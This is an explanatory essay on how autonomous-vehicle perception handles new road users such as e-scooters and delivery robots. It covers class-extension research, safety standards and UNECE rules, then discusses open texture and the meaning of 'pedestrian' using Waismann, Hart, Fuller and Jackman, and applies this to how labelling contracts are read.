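Shoeb and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Continental and the Technical University of Berlin, try to avoid the problem by leaving the old network untouched. Theirs is a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They trained it on the 19 benchmark classes of Cityscapes and then extended it in four steps:

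1. **Flag.** A small extra module compares how well each pixel fits a general model of unknown things with how well it fits the known classes.
2. **Search.** The software looks through unlabelled images for more examples of a flagged object. The user can type a word ("e-scooter" is one of the paper's examples) or pick a picture. The software compares the query with the stored objects as lists of numbers and returns the closest.
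3. **Extend.** The engineers freeze every weight in the old network and train a new, much smaller branch for the new class. It has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly 4% of the original number.
4. **Separate.** An extra term in the training penalty pushes the new class away from the old ones, so that the new branch doesn't claim pixels that belong to, say, a bicycle.

The flagging score is the logarithm of a ratio, the object's fit to "unknown" divided by its fit to the best-matching known class. With made-up values of 0.8 for unknown and 0.1 for the best known class, the score is ln(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2.1, and the software flags the object. Once a scooter branch is added and fits the same pixels at 0.9, the score drops to ln(0.8 / 0.9), or about −0.1, and the software no longer flags it. The flagging module doesn't need retraining each time a class is added.

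The new objects came from two video collections of street obstacles, the Street Obstacle Sequences and the Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences. The collections contain 16 kinds of object that the Cityscapes training had not covered. The researchers trained the new branches on 80% of the examples that their search retrieved and tested them on the rest.

The score for each class is the number of pixels the network got right, divided by the total of right, wrong and missed pixels, on a scale from 0 to 100:

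| Class | Score | Old or new |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 classes | 80.3 | old |
| Bicycle | 78.4 | old |
| Motorcycle | 67.8 | old |
| Rider | 63.5 | old |
| Average of 16 classes | about 78 | new |
| Trash can | 95.3 | new |
| Skateboard | 76.5 | new |
| Scooter | 61.0 | new |
| Crutch | 54.6 | new |

A network would score 61 if it marked as many pixels as the scooter covers and got about three quarters of them right. Among the new classes, only crutches and bottles scored lower. All three are thin or small, and the network processes images at two sevenths of their original resolution, so it loses fine detail such as a scooter's stem.

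The averages are encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show that a car could recognise e-scooter riders. The paper doesn't say whether anybody was riding the scooters, and most of the other new objects (garden gnomes, buckets, chairs) don't take part in traffic. It also doesn't say whether the researchers put all the examples from each video in either the training or the test set, as Rasch and Pai did, to prevent what Abrecht and colleagues call leakage between the two.

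Finding the unknown objects was harder than learning them. The F1 score for finding them, which combines recall and precision, was 80 on the first collection and 54 on the second. If recall and precision were equal, a score of 54 would mean that the software missed nearly half of the unknown objects and nearly half of its alarms were false. Two rival methods with three and six times as many parameters scored at most 58 on the second collection. On the first collection, the search step ranked the right label first about 80% of the time with pictures and 68% with words. On the second, it did so 63% of the time with pictures and 65% with words.

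Freezing the original network also limits the new branch, which has to work with whatever features that network extracts. If those features don't separate a scooter rider from a walker, a small branch can do little to tell them apart. Sixteen separate branches would also add about 21 million parameters, two thirds the size of the original network, so Shoeb and colleagues suggest training several new classes together.

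### Solid, but nameless

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. The Delft Prius does this by grouping laser points into clusters. A trained network can also divide the space around the car into small cubes and estimate which are occupied and which way their contents are moving. Neither method needs a class for e-scooters, one-wheels or future kinds of road user, or forces them into a wrong class.

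These methods give an object's position, its size and, after a few scans, its speed, but not how it is likely to behave. A solid object of human height beside the road could be a parking meter, a pedestrian about to cross or a rider with one foot on the deck. Shoeb and colleagues describe the standard approach as keeping a larger safety margin around anything unknown, because its behaviour is unknown too.

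The margin can slow the car considerably. Suppose a car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and its planner must always be able to stop before a motionless object could get into its path. If the object is labelled a bin, the car can drive past normally. If it has no label, the planner has to allow for whichever known road user would get there first, either a pedestrian stepping off at 1.4 metres per second or a scooter accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared.

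| Distance from object to the car's path | Earliest arrival | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.7 s (pedestrian) | 3.1 m/s (7 mph) |
| 2 m | 1.4 s (pedestrian) | 7.4 m/s (16 mph) |
| 3 m | 2.0 s (scooter) | 10.8 m/s (24 mph) |

A car that kept to these speeds past every unclassified object would crawl down a street on rubbish collection day. That would tempt engineers to assume that unclassified objects stay still, as Uber did. Detecting solid objects works best as a backup to the named classes and as a way to notice new kinds of road user. If unclassified objects in one city start moving along cycle lanes at 15 miles per hour, someone should review the images.

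### Who has to keep looking

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation it meets. Abrecht and colleagues follow the standard's chain of cause and effect. For e-scooters, the chain would start with training data that contains no scooters, which leaves the network unable to tell a rider from a pedestrian. That weakness has no effect until the car encounters a rider. The network then outputs "pedestrian", and the car may drive dangerously.

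The standard sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. As Abrecht and colleagues report, clause 11 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor the system in operation, to check that estimate and to find new risks as the surroundings change. A developer following the standard could therefore be excused for not having an e-scooter class in 2017, but not for failing to look for e-scooters afterwards.

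UL 4600, a standard from the standards organisation UL (2023), covers the safety argument for vehicles that drive themselves. The duties it places on developers over a product's life extend to "changes in object types, changes in behaviors". A developer may exclude something from the operational design domain, the conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in, but must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a company that doesn't drive in snow still has to plan for snow that nobody forecast. E-scooters are a harder case, because a company can keep its cars off the road when snow is forecast but has no forecast for scooters.

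Standards like these bind a company only where a law, contract or court requires it to follow them. Binding international rules are now close. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted its first rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules depend on a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafters relied more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. An authority would therefore judge whether a car can handle e-scooters largely by questioning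 the manufacturer's argument that it can.

The phrase that would fit the e-scooter best, "dynamic element types", is a proposed amendment to the guidance on the safety-case paragraph. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed it on 29 April in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The draft guidance included the words "no new behaviours or traffic flows", apparently as a condition for relying on an existing safety case in new circumstances. WMG wanted this to read "no new behaviours or traffic flows density or dynamic element types". With that wording, a manufacturer couldn't treat a city full of e-scooters as equivalent to one without them just because the roads and traffic were similar. The proposal isn't evidence that the drafters accepted the change, and the guidance as a whole is still waiting for a vote.

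| Text | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Sets the conditions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems, with mutual recognition between countries | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Gives countries a common text to build into their own law | Adopted in June; each country decides what to incorporate |
| Guidance and interpretation document | Explains both | Up for possible adoption in March 2027 |

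The delay for Regulation No. 185 is procedural. The United Nations notified the member countries of the text on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one fifth of them object, it counts as adopted and enters into force six months later, at the end of January 2027. The date for the guidance comes from UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

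The United States works under the global technical regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation, and must give its reason in writing if it finds it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and has kept the consultation open until July 2027.

Delivery robots fit these texts less well than scooters do. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal to read "other road user" as any entity that uses publicly accessible roads, which would cover a robot. But the proposal then describes two groups: users who know the traffic rules, and other sentient beings, such as children and animals, who can't be expected to respond predictably. A Starship robot fits neither group well, because it is programmed with some of the rules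 but isn't sentient.

The draft UN rules also require reports after a vehicle goes into service. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three kinds: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. A new kind of road user ought to appear in the periodic reports, but only if the form has a suitable category, and "Non-Motorist: Other" is barely adequate. Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven as well, because crash counts mean little without them. For e-scooters, a regulator would also need to know how many riders the cars met. Consumer Reports warns that without independent checking, a safety case could become a formality in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. This is a particular concern for new kinds of road user, because a manufacturer that hasn't noticed them can't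 address them in its safety case.

Some systems already on the road may be exempt from BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, which includes guidance on what developers should do after deployment. It does not apply to any system that was in operation or under development before its publication.

End-to-end networks pose a different problem because they have no class list to extend. Engineers can add recordings of scooters to the training data, but the network has no "e-scooter" output whose recall they could compare before and after. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, citing the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions and of tracing the cause of an accident. The group's next phase starts with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

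## Old category or new kind

Annotators who go back to old images and change a scooter rider's label from "pedestrian" to "e-scooterist" may be correcting a mistake, or they may be applying a new meaning to images that earlier annotators labelled correctly. The answer depends on what "pedestrian" meant when the earlier annotators used it. Since the 1940s, philosophers of language and law have disagreed about how far a word's past use can settle whether it applies to things nobody had encountered before.

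### Waismann's cat

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term open texture in "Verifiability" (1945). Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

Waismann argues against the theory that observations can conclusively verify a statement about the world. He imagines checking that there is a cat next door by going in, seeing the animal, patting it and making it purr. He then supposes that the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, and asks whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. People's past use of "cat" doesn't settle the question, because they never needed the word for such a creature.

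He makes the same point about gold, which chemists of his time could define by its spectrum. A substance might one day pass every test for gold but also emit an unknown kind of radiation. People define gold only in contrast to some other metals because that is enough for their needs, so the concept stays undefined in other respects.

Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because its use already fluctuates, and a more accurate rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. No rule can remove open texture, because nobody knows where the next gap will appear. Greek law, for example, counts the rider of an e-scooter as a pedestrian if the scooter can't exceed 6 kilometres per hour. That limit classifies riders whatever their scooter's top speed, but it doesn't help classify a delivery robot,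 which has no rider.

Shapiro and Roberts suggest that some gaps open when a word's normal use relies on an assumption that stops being true. They take the example of "mother" from Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine made it possible for these to be different women, it became pointless to ask which was the "real" mother. "Pedestrian" similarly combined being a person, standing upright on the pavement and moving at walking pace. E-scooter riders are people standing upright on the pavement, but they move faster than walking pace, while delivery robots move along the pavement at walking pace but aren't people.

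According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers faced with a new case can decide whether an existing word covers it, let the word take on several senses, or coin new words. People have tried all three with the new road users. Waymo's labelling rules put e-scooter riders under "pedestrian", Pennsylvania gave "pedestrian" a legal sense that includes robots, and France added a new term to its highway code.

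An old category can be well made and still have gaps. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, quotes a later book in which Waismann says that language, like law, has gaps that people usually notice and fill only when something happens. Waismann thought a concept was good if it served its purpose. By that standard, the "pedestrian" class in a 2012 dataset was a good one for the streets of that year.

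Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. In labelling, an annotator may hesitate over a scooter rider because the word's meaning does not settle the case or because they do not know the rule. Waymo's labellers can look the answer up, so their hesitation is not evidence of open texture.

### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagines a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park, an example that lawyers still argue about. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart says that a general word needs a core of standard cases that nobody doubts, but that it also has a "penumbra" of debatable ones. New inventions keep adding to the penumbra. The facts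 don't dictate how to decide these cases, so whoever applies the rule has to choose. The choice can still be reasonable, but the reasons are about what the law ought to be.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains why better drafting can't prevent this. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete. When they ban vehicles from the park, they choose quiet over cars, buses and motorcycles, but they haven't chosen between quiet and the pleasure of children in electric toy cars, because the question hasn't come up. When a toy car arrives, whoever decides whether to allow it makes the aim more definite and settles what "vehicle" means in the rule.

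The people who built the early driving datasets wanted a label that would help a car find people. They had no reason to ask whether the label should also indicate speed, since nearly everyone on foot moves at about the same pace.

The research project COHUBICOL applies Hart's rule to someone who arrives at a park by scooter. The rider wonders whether "vehicle" covers only things that can reach a certain speed, decides that the rule is meant to protect passers-by, and rides in. A police officer then fines the rider.

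Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, thought that Hart was wrong about the easy cases too. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but it would be odd for a rule about traffic to forbid a monument. Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that a word's ordinary meaning fixes the core of a rule.

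Fuller adds the example of a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but isn't asleep yet. Although only the passenger was sleeping, Fuller suggests that a judge could free him and fine the other man while staying faithful to the law, because it is aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom. In his view, easy cases are easy because everyone can see what the rule is for.

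Labelling has cases like Fuller's truck. A person walking down the aisle of a passing bus is certainly on foot, but if an annotator labelled that person a pedestrian, the network would learn to detect someone whom the car can't hit separately from the bus. The annotator would have to know what the label is for, because the word "pedestrian" doesn't settle the question.

According to Bix, Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Waismann but changed its use. Waismann's cases are extreme and mostly imaginary, while Hart expected doubtful cases to turn up regularly. The e-scooter is much closer to Hart's toy car than to Waismann's giant cat. Bix also argues that Hart defends letting judges decide mainly on policy grounds, because rules work better if the people applying them have room to deal with what their authors didn't foresee.

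That policy works better for a court than for a team of annotators. An appeal court can correct a judge, and later judges can follow the correction. If a hundred annotators each use their own judgement about scooter riders, the network trains on contradictory labels.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts a story about an isolated island people from the philosopher Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982). On the island, every bird flies and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves". One of them, Edwin, believes that all aves are living things and that only aves can fly. Both beliefs are true on the island, so nothing he has said shows whether "ave" means *bird* or *flying thing*.

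Then aeroplanes arrive. If Edwin first sees one in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands and turns out to be a machine, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he says it isn't an ave, and when it takes off, he concludes that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he thinks he is using the word as he always has, but what it now means depends on where he first saw the plane.

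Jackman gives a real example from the naming of zebras. Around 1820 naturalists named a Kenyan type "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a different-looking type from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. In that case the sentence "Grant's zebra has striped feet", written in 1820, would have been false, because the Zimbabwean animals have no stripes on their feet. As history turned out, the sentence is true.

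Jackman uses such cases to argue for temporal externalism, the view that later developments in the use of a word help determine what earlier speakers meant by it. Many philosophers accept that meaning depends on things outside a speaker's head, such as the history of a name or how the rest of the community uses a word. A speaker who says "contract" means what the community means by it, even without knowing the details. Jackman sees no good reason to count past and present use but not future use.

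Critics object that the future can't cause the past, but Jackman replies that it doesn't have to. When someone's lottery number comes up five days after they bought the ticket, it becomes correct to say that they bought the winning ticket, though nothing travelled back in time to change it.

A later way of settling a word counts only if it keeps enough of the community's firmly held beliefs and no rival way keeps significantly more. Otherwise, the community has changed the word's meaning. "Girl", for instance, once applied to children of both sexes. Earlier speakers who used it for boys were not mistaken, because its meaning has since changed.

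Before e-scooters, "pedestrian" was a little like "ave". People could believe that anyone standing on a pavement was a pedestrian and also that pedestrians moved at walking pace. An annotator who first saw an e-scooter rider waiting among walkers at a crossing might keep the belief about pavements and give up the one about pace. An annotator who first saw a rider passing cars in a bike lane might do the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because roller skaters were already moving faster than walking pace on pavements.

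### If people found it out

One answer to the annotators' question is that e-scooter riders had always belonged to one of the old categories, and people found out which. This view works best for natural kinds such as gold. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and many philosophers would say that people had been talking about the element with that number all along.

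The same view fits words with a general enough written definition. Cityscapes had defined a "rider" as anyone relying on a device to move, and California's 1999 definition of a motorized scooter already covered Bird's machines when they appeared. An annotator or a police officer only had to check the definition. Most American states define "vehicle" so broadly that one-wheels probably qualified as soon as they arrived. Estonian law defines a pedestrian as a person, which has always excluded delivery robots.

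English judges also talk as if they were discovering which category a vehicle already belongs to. In the City Mantis case, the High Court ruled that a small electric scooter was a motor vehicle and ordered a conviction for a ride that had taken place before the ruling. That would be strange if the scooter had become a motor vehicle only on the day of the judgment.

An e-scooter is an artefact, so it has no hidden nature like an atomic number. An engineer could take one apart completely without learning whether its rider is a pedestrian. One can only find out what people who used the word "pedestrian" had committed themselves to, and sometimes they had not committed themselves to either answer. Shapiro and Roberts think this open texture is easiest to accept for words such as "car" and "chair".

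Disagreement alone doesn't refute the view. The English courts that disagreed over whether a bicycle is a carriage could all be right, because they were interpreting different Acts. The Mixed Signals dataset is a harder case. Its class definitions and annotator instructions describe the same labels but put e-scooters in different classes, and studying scooters further wouldn't show which document was correct.

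### If nothing settled it

Waismann and Hart point towards another answer, that there was no fact about whether a scooter rider was a pedestrian until somebody decided. Waymo's rule reads like such a decision, but it names skateboards and Segways, not one-wheels. A one-wheel resembles both, so an annotator who labels its rider a pedestrian has good reasons but still goes slightly beyond the text.

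The gap in categories is clearest for delivery robots. California had no settled category for them when a Waymo car hit one in West Hollywood. Waymo's spokesperson called the robot an "inanimate object", a description with no basis in the state's vehicle code.

This answer has trouble explaining mistakes. If an annotator in 2012 had labeled an e-scooter rider a "tram", the label would have been wrong, even though no one had ruled on the case. So past use settles many cases, and anyone who holds this view has to say where it stops settling them. Hart would say it stops at the edge of a word's core meaning, but Fuller's truck suggests that words don't reliably show where that edge is.

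Hart's view is also hard to reconcile with punishment. If nothing made the City Mantis a motor vehicle before the High Court ruled, its rider, Paul King, was convicted of breaking a rule that didn't yet cover him. The High Court held that the judge who had acquitted King had misdirected himself in law, which implies that the question already had a right answer. Hart can reply that a decision may be better or worse supported even when nothing dictates it, so an appeal court can still overturn a bad one. That is a reasonable defence of appeal courts, but a weaker defence of convicting King, who had to guess whether the rule covered him before he set off.

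### If later use settles it

On Jackman's view, the meaning of "pedestrian" in an old dataset could depend on what annotators and engineers did later. If they had all come to treat scooter riders as a separate group, it would be fair to say that the old word had never included them.

Datasets still label e-scooter riders in different ways. On Jackman's account, when a community splits and each part develops a word in its own way, neither part is entitled to say what its predecessors meant, and the original word had no definite meaning where the two uses differ. Temporal externalism therefore gives much the same result as the view that nothing settled whether "pedestrian" included e-scooter riders.

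Changes in the law are a further problem. Jackman's later reply to critics, *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, distinguishes between changes people make because they have learned something and changes they make for practical reasons. His theory covers only the first kind. When Wisconsin's legislature provided in 2019 that a person riding an electric scooter is not a pedestrian, it was setting traffic rules and hadn't discovered anything about riders. So on Jackman's account, the Act doesn't show what "pedestrian" meant in Wisconsin in 2018.

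One-wheels are still too rare for people to have settled on how to classify them. Jackman would call the old words unsettled here, which he distinguishes from having no determinate meaning. An unsettled word may turn out to have meant something definite all along, once the community decides how to use it. Delivery robots are a different case, because calling them pedestrians means giving up the belief that pedestrians are people, which is about as firmly held as any belief about pedestrians. Pennsylvania's legal sense of "pedestrian" is therefore a change of meaning, like the change in the meaning of "girl".

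It is also unclear whether temporal externalism applies to artefacts. Haukioja (2019), in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism*, argues that it can be true of some natural kind terms, which leaves open whether it is true of words for road users.

A rival theory, from the philosopher Hartry Field, explains the same cases without appealing to the future. It holds that a word can refer partially to several things at once, so "ave" partially refers to birds and partially to flying things. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. Before the planes came, "some aves are tasty" was true, while "all aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false, because it holds for birds but not for flying things in general.

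Jackman admits that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer either theory, but he thinks his own fits better with how people talk about the past, since they treat earlier speakers as having meant one thing. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* (2020), he argues that people ascribe more definite meanings to past speakers than those speakers' use up to that time could support. So either future use helps fix meaning, which is the view he prefers, or use doesn't ultimately fix meaning.

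Field's theory is more useful to anyone who has to follow a rule today, because they can use it to work out which sentences are safe on every reading. Jackman points out that speakers don't know all of their community's past use either, but an engineer can look up past use.

Whether a new road user fits an old category seems to depend on the word for the category as well as on the machine. E-scooter riders were "riders" in the Cityscapes sense before anyone labelled one. Whether they were pedestrians was probably an open question, since sensible people who knew the relevant facts later answered it in opposite ways. Delivery robots were not pedestrians until a legislature classified them that way.

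### A requirement with two readings

The difference can decide whether a product meets its specification. A carmaker's contract with a software supplier might require the detector to label every pedestrian, and nothing else, as a pedestrian.

The supplier tests the detector on 1,000 people on foot in a city without e-scooters. The detector labels all 1,000 as pedestrians and labels nothing else as a pedestrian, and both companies agree that it passes. After e-scooters arrive, the next test set contains 1,000 people on foot and 50 e-scooter riders, and the detector labels all 1,050 as pedestrians.

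On a narrow reading, a pedestrian is a person on foot. On a wide reading, the word also covers a person standing on a small device, as in Waymo's rules. A competing detector labels the 50 riders "other":

| Reading of "pedestrian" | Detector that labels riders "pedestrian" | Detector that labels riders "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: people on foot | broken, with 50 wrong labels | met |
| Wide: people on foot or standing on a small device | met | broken, with 50 pedestrians missed |

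No detector, however well engineered, can satisfy both readings once even one rider appears. Labelling the rider "pedestrian" breaks the narrow reading, and withholding the label breaks the wide one. The old test set couldn't have revealed this conflict because it had no riders, and without riders the two readings describe the same 1,000 people.

If people can find out what the word always meant, either the carmaker or the supplier was right from the day they signed, and the other has been in breach without knowing it. If nothing settled the meaning, a judge or arbitrator has to choose one, and that choice will apply to work the supplier has already delivered. If later use settles it, the two companies would have to wait to see how the industry uses the word, and they would have no answer if usage stayed split. On Field's theory, "the detector meets the requirement" is now neither true nor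 false, which makes it hard to certify the detector.

Fuller would ask what the requirement is for. If the carmaker wants its cars to give way at crossings to everyone who might step or roll out, the wide reading fits. If the planner uses the label to predict walking pace, the narrow reading fits. His method runs into difficulty here because the same label serves both purposes, and each needs a different reading.

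The companies could instead agree on a requirement that leaves the doubtful cases open: "Every person on foot must be labelled pedestrian, a person standing on a small device may be, and nothing else may be." Both detectors in the table meet this requirement, because it allows either label for scooter riders. On its own it would be dangerous, since a detector that reported nothing for a scooter rider would also pass. The contract would therefore have to require the system to detect every person near the road, whatever the label. It would also have to define "small device", and it may well be unclear whether the next machine fits the definition.

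### Speed, mass and a person on board

A more ambitious fix is to drop category names and write the requirement in terms of measurable properties, such as speed, mass and whether a person is on board. For example, the carmaker might require that, for every moving object, the position predicted three seconds ahead is within 2 metres of the true one.

Software fails if it assumes that a fast scooter rider moves at walking pace, but it can pass if it uses the rider's measured speed, even if it calls the rider a pedestrian. Because nobody has to categorize the rider, the requirement works equally well for a one-wheel, including one that the test team has never heard of. For predicting motion, this is a clear improvement on the requirement about labels.

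Hart's 1961 chapter warns against making a rule certain by picking out some features of the plain case and insisting that the rule covers everything with those features and nothing else. Hart thought that this settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they are. The rule then covers things that its makers would have wanted to leave out. Limits for small electric vehicles already cause a similar problem. A scooter capable of 25 kilometres per hour falls outside Germany's category, though its rider needs the same care from a car as someone on a scooter capable of 20.

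Measured limits can be changed one number at a time, but the delivery robot is harder to accommodate because it has an unusual combination of properties. The table assumes a 75-kilogram person, a 20-kilogram scooter, a 27-pound one-wheel and robots without cargo.

| Road user | Speed (m/s) | Mass (kg) | Kinetic energy (J) | Person there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.4 | 75 | 74 | yes |
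| E-scooter rider at 25 km/h | 6.9 | 95 | 2,300 | yes |
| One-wheel rider at 19 mph | 8.5 | 87 | 3,100 | yes |
| Robot at Virginia's 2017 limits | 4.5 | 23 | 230 | no |
| Robot at Pennsylvania's footpath limits | 5.4 | 249 | 3,600 | no |

For the first three rows, a requirement that protects people can treat the moving object and the person at risk as the same thing. This doesn't work for the robots, because they carry no one. The large robot is comparable in energy to the one-wheel rider, so people on the pavement need protection from it. But because no one is on board, a car could reasonably hit it, as it could a bin, to avoid something worse. The requirement therefore needs separate clauses for how much harm an object could do and how much harm a collision would do to it.

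Some of these properties are also hard to measure from a moving car. A lidar doesn't show what a box weighs, and a 23-kilogram robot carrying 23 kilograms of groceries has twice its empty mass but the same outline. Speed is little help with something waiting at a kerb. Software can check whether a person is on board only by recognising people, which takes a trained detector with a label for them. The requirement was supposed to do without categories, but this check relies on one, "person", and the software can still get it wrong.

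The term "on board" also has gaps. The robot in West Hollywood had no one on board, but a supervisor in an office was controlling it. The supervisor may matter as much as a rider would for predicting what the robot will do next, but a list of speed, mass and occupancy leaves the supervisor out. The drafters could add "under remote control" to the list, which would be the kind of amendment Waismann expected every definition to need sooner or later.

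A car must also take into account things that can't be measured. A robot that has a pedestrian's right of way in Florida might not have it in another state, even at the same speed and mass. For that part of the requirement, the drafters have to name the legal category and update the requirement when the law changes.
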